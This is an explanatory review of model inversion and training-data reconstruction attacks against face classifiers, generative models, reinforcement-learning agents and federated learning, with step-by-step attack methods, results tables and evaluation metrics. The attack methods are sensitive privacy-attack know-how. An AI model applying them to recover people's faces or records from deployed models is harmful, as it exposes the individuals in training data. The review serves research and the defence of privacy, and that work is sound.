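# Model inversion and privacy leakage in generative models, reinforcement learning and federated learning

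## What does an attacker see in each setting?

Model inversion is the attempt to work back from a trained machine-learning model to its training data. A hospital that would never publish its patients' scans may still publish a model trained on them, or sell access to one. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that releasing a model differs from releasing its data, because someone who has only the model must mount an attack to learn anything about the records. How hard that attack is depends a good deal on what an outsider can observe of the finished model or its training.

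Researchers developed model inversion against classifiers, and the early literature on privacy attacks mostly stayed close to that case. Rigaki and Garcia (2020) reviewed more than 40 papers in *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning* and found that the vast majority dealt with models trained on labelled examples. They knew of no privacy attack on reinforcement learning, although Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) had described one the year before in *How You Act Tells a Lot*.

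### Models, training and gradients

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of named classes. Given a photograph, a face-recognition classifier returns a score for each person on its list, and the person with the highest score is its answer. Developers build such a model by supervised learning. They collect correctly labeled examples and adjust the model's weights until its scores match the labels. The weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into scores.

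The adjustment relies on the gradient, the list of numbers that gives, for each weight, the change that would reduce the model's error on some batch of data. Rigaki and Garcia write one step of training as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η g

Here θₜ stands for the weights at step t, g for the gradient averaged over a batch of records, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The minus sign is there because g points in the direction of increasing error. Training repeats this step many times. The gradient depends on the current weights and on the records in the batch, so different records generally produce different gradients.

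A generative model produces new material of the same kind as its training data, such as text, pictures or sound. A classifier typically models p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x, while a generative model that needs no labels models p(x), the probability of the input itself. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, does this explicitly. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words that appear in a text gives the likelihood of the whole text. A generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator, learns to produce convincing samples but doesn't calculate how probable each one is.

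A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. In an example from a survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning (Lei, Ye and colleagues, 2023), the agent is a self-driving car, and its environment is the road, the signs and the other vehicles. At each step the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. It then gets a reward, a single number that rates the outcome. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. One step of experience (state, action, reward, next state) is a transition, and a sequence of transitions is a trajectory. According to *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues, 2021), a single trajectory may contain hundreds of linked transitions, and nothing in it corresponds to the label in supervised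 learning.

Federated learning trains a model where the data is held. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), from Google, introduced it for phones, to learn from what people type and photograph without collecting any of it centrally. In each round, a server sends the current weights to some of the participating devices, called clients. Each client computes an update on its own data and returns only that update, and the server averages the updates into a new model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives typical figures for phones of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds in total. When the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, there are usually between 2 and 100 of them.

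The update can take two forms. In the simpler version a client sends the gradient computed at the weights it has just received. More often it saves on communication by taking several training steps locally and sending the weights it ends up with. The server then knows only the start and the end. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) spells out what that leaves. After three local steps, for instance, the server can compute

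w₀ − w₃ = η (g₀ + g₁ + g₂)

When a client takes three local steps, the server gets the sum of three gradients, each taken at different weights, and the intermediate weights w₁ and w₂ never leave the client. Real clients may take far more steps. By the formula of McMahan and colleagues, a client that makes 20 passes over 600 records in batches of 50 takes 240 steps before it sends its update.

### Degrees of access

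Security researchers describe attackers by what they can access. Black-box access means access only to a model's answers, as when a company runs the model on its own machines and customers send in queries. White-box access means access to the weights. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a label for review papers in security research), make finer distinctions. A black-box service may return a confidence score for every class or only the name of the top class, and it may cap the number of queries. A model installed on customers' devices gives white-box access to any customer who takes the software apart. Grey-box cases fall between the two, as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its weights.

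Definitions of the strongest attacker, called white-box, differ. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the system, including its training data. That definition suits the study of attacks that make a model misbehave, but an attacker who already has the training data doesn't need to recover it by inversion. For privacy attacks, the workable definition is the narrower one, an attacker with access to the model's weights.

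Attackers also have prior knowledge, which is whatever they know about the data before they look at the model. For example, someone attacking a face classifier can download public photographs of faces and learn from them what features a reconstructed face should have, such as two eyes and a nose.

In federated learning, the attacker is usually assumed to be whoever runs the server. An honest-but-curious server follows the training protocol, but its operator tries to learn private data from the updates clients send. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) treats this as the main privacy concern in real deployments and distinguishes it from a malicious server, whose operator alters the model or the training procedure to make clients leak more. Clients can also be attackers. Avent and colleagues point out that a client can inspect every message from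 the server in the rounds it joins, which gives it white-box access to the model at that point in training.

### Four attacks and the question each one answers

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Domingo-Ferrer observes that if a model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, finding out that a neighbour's record was among them reveals the neighbour's diagnosis, even if the data had no column for the disease.

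In model inversion, the attacker tries to learn what the training data looked like. The attacker has no record to work from and may start with only the name of a class. According to NIST, inverting a classifier produces a class representative, an input that the classifier rates as highly typical of the class but that need not resemble any one training record. Other authors use the term more loosely. *SoK* (2026), a different review with the same label, covers attacks that exploit explanations of a model's answers. It also counts inferring a single hidden attribute as model inversion, and calls this partial inversion.

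Extraction attacks apply to generative models. The attacker wants to know which training records the model will output if prompted in the right way, and success depends on the model having memorised them. "Model extraction", which means copying the model itself, is a separate subject.

In gradient inversion, the attacker tries to recover the records that produced a given gradient. The attack targets a message sent during training and does not need the finished model. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that, for a simple model that treats text as a collection of words, the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words a user has typed. The *SoK* of 2026 leaves such attacks out of its main corpus because the gradient is a by-product of communication between the parties. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), by contrast, groups membership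 inference, model inversion and extraction into a single family of attacks that run from the model back to the data.

Reconstruction is an outcome in which the attacker obtains a close copy of a particular training record. Model inversion, extraction and gradient inversion can each lead to this outcome, but they can also produce something that is only typical of the data.

### The settings compared

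| Setting | What is exposed | What is private | What the attacker can steer by | When the exposure happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Scores for named classes, or only the top label; the weights, if released | The labelled training records | The score of a chosen class | After training, at each query |
| Generative model | Samples, and sometimes likelihoods; the weights, if released | The training texts, images or recordings | The likelihood, where there is one; otherwise the samples alone | After training, at each query |
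| Reinforcement-learning agent | Actions, and sometimes the probability of each action; the weights, if released | The environment in which the agent trained and the trajectories gathered there | How well a guessed environment accounts for the actions | After training, whenever the agent acts |
| Federated learning | Each client's updates, and the shared weights | The records held by each client | How closely guessed records reproduce the update | During training, round after round |

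An attacker needs a signal that separates better guesses from worse ones, because blind search fails. As Domingo-Ferrer points out, finding a record that contains H bits of information by trying every possibility is as hard as guessing a random H-bit cryptographic key, which is already computationally infeasible at 64 bits. A photograph contains far more information than that. With a classifier, the signal is the class score. The attacker alters the guessed image slightly, keeps the change if the score for the chosen person rises, and repeats.

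The class score is unusually convenient because an attacker can use it both to specify the target and to evaluate every guess. Generative models often lack a way to specify the target, since an image generator trained without labels has no class for a given person. The attacker can still evaluate guesses by their likelihood under the model, but likelihood tends to be higher for typical outputs, and a very likely sentence may be a stock phrase that is not specific to any person.

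A reinforcement learning agent gives the attacker a more indirect signal. Pan and colleagues frame their attack as inferring what environment would have taught the agent to act as it does. They describe this problem as ill-posed because several environments can explain the same policy, so they assume that the attacker already knows either constraints that the environment must satisfy or a list of candidate environments.

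It is also less obvious what an attacker could recover from an agent. An agent may collect experience using the policy it has learned so far and discard each batch after use, so that no fixed dataset ever exists. Pan and colleagues therefore conclude that membership inference, which asks whether a single data point was used in training, does not apply to agents, and they treat the workings of the environment as the secret. Gomrokchi and colleagues study agents that learn from a stored batch of trajectories collected by another policy. Membership inference does apply in that setting, but their work covers only agents trained in that way. Fan, Wattenhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Privacy in RL for Sequential Decision-making in the Age of LLMs*, add that the sensitive information in a trajectory often lies in the pattern across its steps, so an attacker who recovered isolated states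 might still miss it.

Federated learning exposes model updates, which are much closer to the data than a finished model is, because each update reflects only one client's records, and sometimes a single small batch of them, rather than the whole training set. The attacker can guess the records, compute the update they would have caused and compare it with the real one. How often a client's records are exposed varies. Avent and colleagues expect a phone to take part in a given training task usually only once, while a hospital in a small consortium may contribute to every round and so expose the same records repeatedly.

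An attack built for classifiers therefore works in a new setting only if that setting provides a substitute for the class score. The attacker must be able to use it to grade guesses finely enough to move towards actual training data rather than data that is merely plausible.

The rows of the table can overlap because federated learning is a way of training, not a kind of model, and can be combined with each of the others. McMahan and colleagues intended it for both image classifiers and language models from the start. A language model trained this way is exposed through its updates during training and through its samples afterwards. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (Bhujel, Shi and colleagues, 2026) considers federated learning with agents. The robots do not share their camera images or actions, but they send the server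 one gradient per step, in order. The server's operator knows the model's design, its current weights, the possible actions and the learning rule, and also has trajectories from similar tasks to practise on.

Generative models and agents also overlap. *Leaky Students* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has become a key method for improving the reasoning of language models. A model trained this way is both a generative model and a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next word as the action. Fan and colleagues warn that when the rewards come from human feedback, the data to protect include traces of the people who gave the ratings.

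## How does model inversion work against a classifier?

The first model inversion attack targeted a formula for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes. Medical researchers had therefore fitted a linear regression, which predicts the dose from a weighted sum of a patient's age, height, weight, medical history and genes. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked whether an attacker with this formula could run it in reverse to learn a patient's genetic variants. Their attacker already knows the patient's stable dose and some background, such as age and race.

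The attack tries every possibility. One of the two genes, VKORC1, comes in three combinations of variants. The attacker feeds each combination into the formula along with the known facts and compares the predicted dose with the real one. The attacker then weights each candidate by how well the doses agree and by how common its values are among patients, and picks the candidate with the highest weight. This identified the right combination for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common one. For the other gene, CYP2C9, the attack did no better than guessing, and neither did a model trained specifically to predict that gene.

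The attacker's guesses of VKORC1 were only about 3 percentage points more accurate for the 2,644 patients whose records were used to fit the formula than for other patients. So most of the attacker's gain came from a general relationship between genes and dose rather than from the participants' own records.

An attacker can't try every possible photograph. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes an attack on face-recognition models that uses a guided search instead. Commercial services often returned a confidence score with each name, and the attack used this score to guide the search. It was tested on three small neural networks that took 10,304-pixel images as input and were trained on seven photographs of each of 40 people. The attacker knew only a person's label and started from a blank image.

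To judge the results, the researchers showed online workers each recovered face alongside five photographs and asked them to pick the matching person or say that nobody matched. For the simplest network, the workers were right 75% of the time overall, and up to 87% of the time when the target was among the five. Random guessing would have scored just under 20%. The two more complex networks gave fainter or blurrier faces.

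### The objective and a small example

In its general form, the attack on a class y looks for the input x that maximises

log p(y|x) + λ log p(x)

The first term is the logarithm of the model's score for the class. The second term measures how plausible x is as an input of the right kind, such as a photograph of a face, and λ sets its weight. When λ is 1, the solution is the most probable input given the class, because Bayes' rule makes p(x|y) proportional to p(y|x) times p(x). Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart set the second term to zero when they reconstructed faces, so their attack used only the model's score.

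The search uses the same calculus as training, but it adjusts the input instead of the weights. The attacker computes how the score would change with each pixel, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats.

A model with two features is enough to show what comes out. Take a logistic model with weights (2, −1), which gives the class the score

p(y|x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2x₁ − x₂))

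The gradient of the log score with respect to the input is (1 − score) × (2, −1). At the starting point (0, 0) the score is 0.5, so the gradient is (1, −0.5). Every later step points the same way, and the score approaches 1 as the input grows without limit. To get a definite answer, the attacker needs to restrict the input, for example to a length of 1, which is a very crude plausibility term. The best input is then the weight vector divided by its length, √5, which gives (0.894, −0.447) and a score of 0.90.

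Now suppose that the class had two training records, (1, 0) and (0.6, −0.8). Both have length 1, and the model gives each a score of 0.88. The recovered point lies midway between them in direction and scores higher than either, but it matches neither record. The weights alone determine this point, so any other training set that led to the same weights would produce it too. It is a class representative in the sense defined earlier, and the objective has no term that would move the search from there towards an actual record.

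### Why deep networks needed an image generator

The 2015 method failed on larger networks. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) tested it on three deep face-recognition networks trained on 1,000 people from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The target networks classified the resulting images as the chosen people, but the images looked like meaningless patterns to a human, and a separate classifier recognised the right person in none of them.

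Model inversion is difficult because the search space is so large. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and nearly all combinations of values look like static. Training shapes a network's scores on real photographs but does little to control them on other inputs, so many patterns of static score highly for a given person. An unrestricted search tends to end at one of these patterns, which researchers call adversarial examples.

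Zhang, Jia and colleagues solved this by searching only among images that a generator can produce. They trained a generative adversarial network on photographs of other people, with no overlap with the 1,000 targets. Its generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z, called a latent vector, into an image G(z). A second network, the discriminator D, learns to tell real photographs from generated ones. During the attack all the networks stay fixed, and the attacker adjusts only z to minimise

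−D(G(z)) − λ log C(G(z))

where C is the target model's score for the chosen person. The first part penalises unrealistic images and the second penalises a low score. The attacker runs 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points and keeps the result with the best score.

The usual measure of success is attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separately trained classifier assigns to the targeted person. It rose from 0% to 28%, 44% and 46% on the three networks. When Zhang, Jia and colleagues produced realistic faces using the public photographs but not the target model's score, accuracy was 0%. The generator had never seen the targeted people, so their identities must have come from the target model.

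*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) explains the effect geometrically. The images a generator can produce lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. When the attacker changes z, the image can move only along that surface, which removes the part of the gradient that would have led to static.

The first generator attacks worked poorly when the public photographs differed in style from the private ones. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, tested this with a generator trained on photographs that showed the whole head and the background, against a network trained on closely cropped faces from FaceScrub, a dataset of 530 actors and actresses. The method of Zhang, Jia and colleagues reached only 13%, and their own reached 88%. It works in three stages:

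1. The attacker generates about 2,000 random faces and keeps the 200 that score highest for the target person.
2. The attacker improves each one by gradient steps on its latent representation. Each step crops the image at random before scoring it, so that the score can't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.
3. The attacker crops each finished face in 100 random ways and keeps the 50 faces whose average score holds up best.

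In the second stage, Struppek and colleagues also replaced the usual log score with the Poincaré distance, a measure from hyperbolic geometry. The log score's gradient in the two-feature example contained the factor (1 − score), which shrinks to nothing as the score approaches 1. The same happens in deep networks, where a face can score near 1 while it still has the wrong features, and the search then stalls. The gradient of the Poincaré distance stays large near a score of 1. Restoring the log score lowered accuracy on one FaceScrub model from 94% to 76%, and removing the final selection instead lowered it to 80%.

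This method works with published, pre-trained generators, so an attacker can use one generator against many models. It took about five minutes to produce 200 images on a single graphics processor. But the generator has to suit the target. With a generator trained on faces in works of art, accuracy on the same kind of network was 75% for FaceScrub and 37% for CelebA.

Later variants change either what the attacker searches for or the generator itself. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) searches for a distribution of images for each class, so that the results vary as real photographs of a person do. PPDG-MI (2024) fine-tunes the generator on the reconstructions from a first attack, which brings its output closer to the private data.

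Even with these changes, the attack still produces a class representative rather than a copy of a record. Struppek and colleagues compare their attacker to a police sketch artist and say that recreating the original training images isn't the aim. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, tested how much the attack depends on memorised photographs. They shuffled the names on a face dataset, so that a network could fit the labels only by memorising each picture. The network fitted them almost perfectly, but the attack failed. In a second experiment, they deleted more than 97% of the pixels in each training photograph, and the attack worked about as well as it had on the intact photographs.

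The shuffled classes had no common face for the attack to find, so the result shows that this kind of inversion relies on traits shared across a class. Other attacks might still recover memorised pictures.

### Attacks with less access

All the gradient steps above need white-box access, because the attacker has to backpropagate the score through the model's weights. Black-box attackers see only the model's outputs, which *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) divides into soft labels (the class scores) and hard labels (only the predicted class).

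If a classifier returns soft labels (a confidence score for each class), the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing each pixel slightly and measuring how the score changes. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart tried this in 2015. Each gradient estimate takes about two queries per pixel, or roughly 20,000 queries for their images. They recovered a face from their simplest network in about a minute, but estimated that the attack would take 50 to 80 days on each of the other two. Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 spoiled the recovered image.

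A generator makes black-box attacks much easier because the attacker can search over a latent vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers instead of adjusting every pixel. *PPO-MI* (Shou, 2025) uses a reinforcement-learning agent for this search. The state is the current latent vector, and the action is another vector that the agent proposes. The next state is a weighted average of the two, which keeps the image from changing too abruptly. The agent receives a reward when the target model classifies the generated image as the chosen person, and a bonus when the current and proposed vectors lead to different predictions, which encourages it to explore. *PPO-MI* trains the agent with proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that limits how far the policy can change in one update.

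Shou reports 48.5% accuracy on FaceScrub with this method, slightly above the 47.8% of a white-box attack from 2021. The comparison leaves out Plug & Play Attacks and the stronger white-box methods that followed, so it doesn't show that access to the weights is useless. *Distributional Black-Box Model Inversion Attack with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses several agents and searches for a distribution of latent vectors, as some white-box attacks do.

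Label-only attacks need only the class the model predicts, without confidence scores. According to Shou, a 2022 method called BREP-MI queries points on a sphere around the current latent vector and uses the predicted labels to estimate which direction leads towards the target class. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023) describes an attack that instead uses the target model's labels to train a substitute model, then runs a white-box attack on the substitute. Rounding the confidence scores does not defend against either method, because neither uses them.

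### Generators and agents as the attacker's tools

The "generative model-inversion attack" by Zhang, Jia and colleagues targeted a classifier, although its name suggests an attack on a generative model. The generative model belonged to the attacker, who had trained it on public photographs. Similarly, PPO-MI uses reinforcement learning to attack face classifiers. Its agent starts with no private data and learns about the people in the training set only from the classifier's outputs.

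The success of these attacks is therefore evidence only about classifiers. It doesn't show that private training images can be recovered from a generator, or a training environment from a reinforcement-learning agent.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests on undefended face classifiers show high attack accuracy. ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and VGG16 in the table below are standard designs for image-recognition networks.

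| Dataset | Target model | Attack | Access | Attack accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | ResNet-152 | Plug & Play | White-box | 85.9% | Zhang, Lan and colleagues |
| FaceScrub | DenseNet-121 | PPDG-MI | White-box | 95.7% | Zhang, Lan and colleagues |
| CelebA | ResNet-152 | Plug & Play | White-box | 73.3% | Zhang, Lan and colleagues |
| CelebA | DenseNet-121 | Plug & Play | White-box | 65.1% | Zhang, Lan and colleagues |
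| FaceScrub | ResNet-152 | Plug & Play, standard and tuned | White-box | 82.3% and 96.9% | Smith and colleagues |
| CelebA | ResNet-152 | Plug & Play, standard and tuned | White-box | 45.9% and 69.5% | Smith and colleagues |
| CelebA | VGG16 | PPO-MI | Black-box | 79.7% or 72.6% | Shou |

The black-box figure is the least certain. Shou gives 79.7% for VGG16 in the text but 72.6% in a comparison of network designs, and the paper is also inconsistent about how many queries the attack needs.

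Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) report the tuned results in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. They used the same target models and generator and changed only the attacker's search. They made the steps ten times larger and replaced the Poincaré distance with a variant of the log score whose gradient doesn't vanish when the classifier is nearly certain. These small changes raised accuracy by 15 to 24 percentage points, so a published attack accuracy is best read as a lower limit on how much private information an attacker can extract from a model.

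Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, show how much the attack's success depends on the search. They rescaled an undefended classifier's outputs so that it became more confident about everything, including strangers' faces. Its predicted labels stayed the same, but the accuracy of the standard Plug & Play attack fell from 90% to 56%. The search now reached a near-perfect score while the face was still far from the target, so the score gave little further guidance for improving the face. The model held as much information about the people as before, and a white-box attacker who noticed the rescaling could undo it.

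The two 2026 papers also report different results for the standard attack on CelebA, 73.3% and 45.9%, with the same network design. Each team trained its own target, and the target in the paper with the higher figure recognised new photographs of its 1,000 people more accurately (91.8% against 84.5%), which may explain part of the gap. Zhang, Jia and colleagues proved in 2019 that a model that draws more predictive value from the private features is more open to inversion, if the attacker has a good idea of what inputs look like in general. The percentages also depend on which classifier is used to score the reconstructions.

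## What counts as recovering training data?

Studies of privacy attacks measure success in different ways. Work on face classifiers usually gives attack accuracy, as judged by a second classifier. Work on gradient inversion often gives the PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which measures in decibels how closely a recovered image matches the original. Work on language models counts the passages a model repeats word for word. These figures can't be compared directly. A face may be recognisable without matching any photograph pixel by pixel, and, as the *SoK* of 2026 points out, a high similarity score may come mostly from the background. In a table of patient records, a low average error can hide the exact recovery of one sensitive column.

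### A definition and a benchmark

In another *SoK* review, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a common definition of data reconstruction for image models. They first specify what the attacker starts with: the degree of access to the model, any similar data the attacker holds, and whether the target is a fixed training set or new data that changed the model. The attack must then output a dataset of the same size as the hidden one. Without that limit, an attacker could output every possible picture, which would include the training set but reveal nothing. The attacker may generate extra images and discard some, but may not use the real data to choose which to keep, as earlier studies often did.

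Wen and colleagues score the m images in the output with two numbers:

distance = (1/m) × the sum, over the output images, of the distance from each one to its nearest training image

coverage = (number of different training images that are nearest to some output image) / (number of training images)

A distance of zero counts as exact reconstruction, and a distance below a chosen threshold counts as approximate. Coverage detects repetition. An attack that returned the same real photograph 1,000 times would have a distance of zero but cover only 0.1% of a 1,000-image training set. Coverage means little by itself because even a very poor reconstruction has a nearest match in the training set.

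The table gives results for five of the benchmark's ten attacks, run against a VGG16 network trained on 20,000 CelebA photographs. MI-Face is the 2015 attack by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, and DeepDream adds a penalty for unnatural pixel patterns. Inv-Alignment trains a second network to turn the classifier's scores back into images. Revealer is the generator attack from 2019, and PLGMI is a later one whose generator learns from labels that the target model assigns to public photographs. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, and a lower score means they are more similar. SSIM (structural similarity) is 1 for identical images.

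| Attack | FID | SSIM | PSNR | Coverage, matched by PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-Face | 336.9 | 0.023 | 9.0 dB | 10.1% |
| DeepDream | 370.4 | 0.346 | 14.0 dB | 7.6% |
| Inv-Alignment | 357.9 | 0.328 | 14.3 dB | 8.0% |
| Revealer | 93.0 | 0.162 | 10.7 dB | 32.2% |
| PLGMI | 85.1 | 0.161 | 11.5 dB | 13.5% |

None of the ten attacks reconstructed an image exactly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, PSNR is 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error, so PLGMI's PSNR of 11.5 decibels means a typical error of about 27% of the full brightness range. Which attack is best also depends on the measure. DeepDream has the highest SSIM but the worst FID, and Wen and colleagues judged its faces poor by eye.

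They also asked GPT-4o to judge reconstructions of 1,000 photographs, each of which appeared in six training sets of increasing size. For each photograph, GPT-4o chose which of the six reconstructions looked most like the original. For PLGMI, the reconstruction from the smallest set (1,000 images) won the majority vote 325 times, and the one from the largest set (20,000) won 68 times. PSNR and FID scores, by contrast, were better for the larger sets. One likely reason is that a larger set contains more photographs of each person, so a reconstruction tends to have a closer match among them.

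The GPT-4o result is consistent with a measure of memorisation, which is how much training on a record changes the model's chance of classifying it correctly. The average score fell from 1.0 for the smallest training set to 0.30 for the largest. But a forced choice shows only which candidate is closest, not whether any candidate is a copy. Wen and colleagues also chose the candidates by their PSNR against the real photographs, which an attacker may not do under their own definition.

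### The baseline success rate

A measured success rate needs something to compare it with. The baseline success rate is how often an attacker with the same prior knowledge but no access to the model would guess the record. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, defined protection against reconstruction relative to this prior knowledge. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) describes the baseline as the best result of an "oblivious" attacker. In symbols,

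baseline(η) = the largest value, over all fixed guesses z, of P[d(Z, z) ≤ η]

Here Z is the unknown record, drawn from the distribution that describes the attacker's prior knowledge, d measures distance, and η is the largest error that still counts as success. Differential privacy, a guarantee that limits the influence of any one record on training, also limits how much an attacker can improve on this baseline.

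*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) gives an extreme case, in which an attacker who knows nothing about an image must guess every pixel to within 32 brightness levels out of 255. The chance of guessing one pixel is about one in four, so the baseline chance of guessing all 784 pixels of an image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is about 10⁻⁴⁷². An attacker who has narrowed the record down to ten equally likely candidates has a baseline of 10%. A success rate of 5% would therefore be far above the baseline for the first attacker but worse than guessing for the second.

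The baseline also rises when an attacker needs to match only one of many records. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes an attack that ignores the model and always outputs the same image. If the training set and the permitted error are both large, some training image will probably be close enough to count as a match. The paper therefore recommends measuring false positives too. An evaluator would set the permitted error so that only 1% of the attack's outputs are wrongly counted as successes, and report the true successes at that setting.

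However, a single baseline can hide real leaks. *Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical training set in which half the pictures are the Mona Lisa and the rest are photographs of random citizens. An attacker who always answers "the Mona Lisa" almost never fails, so the baseline is close to 100% and no attack can beat it, even one that does real harm by recovering a citizen's photograph.

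Cohen and colleagues solve this by using the attacker as their own baseline. They run the attack on a model trained on dataset S, then score the output z once against S and once against a fresh dataset T drawn from the same source. The model protects its data if

P[z matches S] ≤ e^ε × P[z matches T] + δ

for every attacker, where ε and δ are small. The Mona Lisa matches both datasets, so it doesn't count against the model. A particular citizen's photograph matches only S. The warfarin study from 2014 included a similar comparison. Its attack did nearly as well on patients outside the training data, so by this standard most of its success was not a leak of training records.

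### A lifelike face may come from the attacker's generator

Suppose an attacker uses a generator trained on public photographs to search for the face of a particular person in a private dataset. The search produces a sharp, natural face, but the generator would also produce one from random numbers, without the target model. The realism therefore comes from the generator, and the target model contributes only whatever makes the face look more like that person than a random face does.

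Wen and colleagues tested how much the attacks depend on the attacker's data by replacing the public images with a similar but separate collection. The generator attacks became moderately worse but still worked, so the attacks were not just copying the attacker's data. In another test, they trained a model on images, some of which had a black square in one corner. Revealer and DeepInversion, an attack that uses statistics stored in the network, reproduced the square. Inv-Alignment never did, even when the attacker's data included images with the square.

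Resemblance to the right person is harder to establish. Researchers usually measure attack accuracy with an evaluation classifier trained on the same private photographs, and for the same task, as the target model. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that this classifier shares the target's mistakes. An attack can find an image that the target scores highly for a particular person even though it doesn't look like them, and the same features often lead to the same error in the evaluation classifier.

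Ho and colleagues used Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model, as a different evaluator. They gave it each reconstruction with four real photographs and asked whether the images showed the same person. On pairs of real photographs, it had accepted 94% of true matches and rejected 96% of false ones. They then re-scored 27 combinations of attack, target and data. In the table, IF-GMI is an attack that also adjusts the generator's internal features. FFHQ is a public collection of face photographs, and MetFaces contains faces from works of art.

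| Attack | Target model and private data | Attacker's public images | Standard accuracy | Accuracy judged by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play | ResNet-152, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 86.8% | 30.3% |
| IF-GMI | ResNet-18, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | ResNet-18, FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLGMI | VGG16, CelebA | CelebA, other people | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLGMI | VGG16, CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |

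No combination reached 80% with Gemini as the new judge. In the worst case, the evaluation classifier accepted 99% of the reconstructions that Gemini rejected. To check whether the classifier was too lenient, Ho and colleagues tested it on photographs of strangers with randomly assigned FaceScrub names. It accepted fewer than 1% of those, compared with 89% of the failed reconstructions. The search had therefore produced something that the classifier responded to but Gemini did not detect.

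Inversion still worked in many cases, since a random face would rarely pass as a particular person. But the high published scores overstate how often it produces a recognisable likeness, especially when the attacker's public images differ from the private ones.

Smith and colleagues found that the standard evaluator can also undercount successes. They scored one set of reconstructions with the usual classifier and again with one trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, which makes it rely more on visible facial structure. The share counted as successes rose from 43% to 90%. The target model had also been trained this way. A low score may therefore reflect an unsuitable evaluator, and a high score may include faces that nobody would recognise.

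### Recovering individual records from the weights

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, found a way to recover individual training images from the weights of a small classifier. It relies on a theorem about networks that sort inputs into two classes and that keep training after they classify every record correctly. Under certain conditions, the weights approach a direction that satisfies

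θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here θ is the list of weights, xᵢ is a training record and yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. Φ is the network's output, and ∇Φ measures how that output changes with each weight. The coefficient λᵢ is never negative, and it is zero for every record that isn't on the margin. The records on the margin are those closest to the boundary between the classes, and the weights are a weighted sum of contributions from these records alone.

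The attacker knows θ and the form of Φ, and looks for records and coefficients that make the equation hold. The method has four steps:

1. Start with random candidates, at least twice as many as there are training records, and give half of them each label.
2. Compute the right-hand side of the equation from the candidates and measure how far it is from the actual weights.
3. Adjust the candidates and coefficients to reduce the gap, with penalties for negative coefficients and for pixel values outside the valid range.
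4. Repeat for 100,000 steps.

Haim and colleagues trained one network to separate animals from vehicles on 500 small colour images from CIFAR-10, and another to separate odd from even MNIST digits. Their attack has one equation for each of the CIFAR-10 network's roughly 4.1 million weights, which is more than the roughly 1.5 million unknown pixel values in its training images. The attack recovered dozens of slightly noisy images that clearly matched specific training images. Ordinary model inversion on the same networks gave blurred images representing each class.

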